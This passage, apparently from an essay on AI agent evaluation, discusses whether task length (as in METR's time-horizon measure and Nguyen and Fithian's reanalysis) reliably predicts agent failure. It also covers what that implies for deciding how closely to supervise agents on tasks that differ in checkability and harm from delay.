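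There is still a good case for using length. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's suite, despite the flat stretch. They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the rapid growth in METR's chart is not an artefact of measuring tasks in hours. Length is also easy to estimate before work starts, and on the screen tasks and the office tasks it still predicted failure, though weakly. An office can use length this way even if length doesn't cause failure.

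Predictions based on length can fail when they are carried over to tasks where the other causes differ. In the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, a program scores every task, the instructions are clear, and nobody is harmed if an agent takes an extra hour. Because checkability, the clarity of the goal and the harm from delay hardly vary, the data can't show whether length matters more than they do. Similarly, a team whose code changes all have automatic tests can reasonably use length to decide which changes need a checkpoint, but that rule won't help it decide how closely to supervise an agent that is writing the team's strategy.
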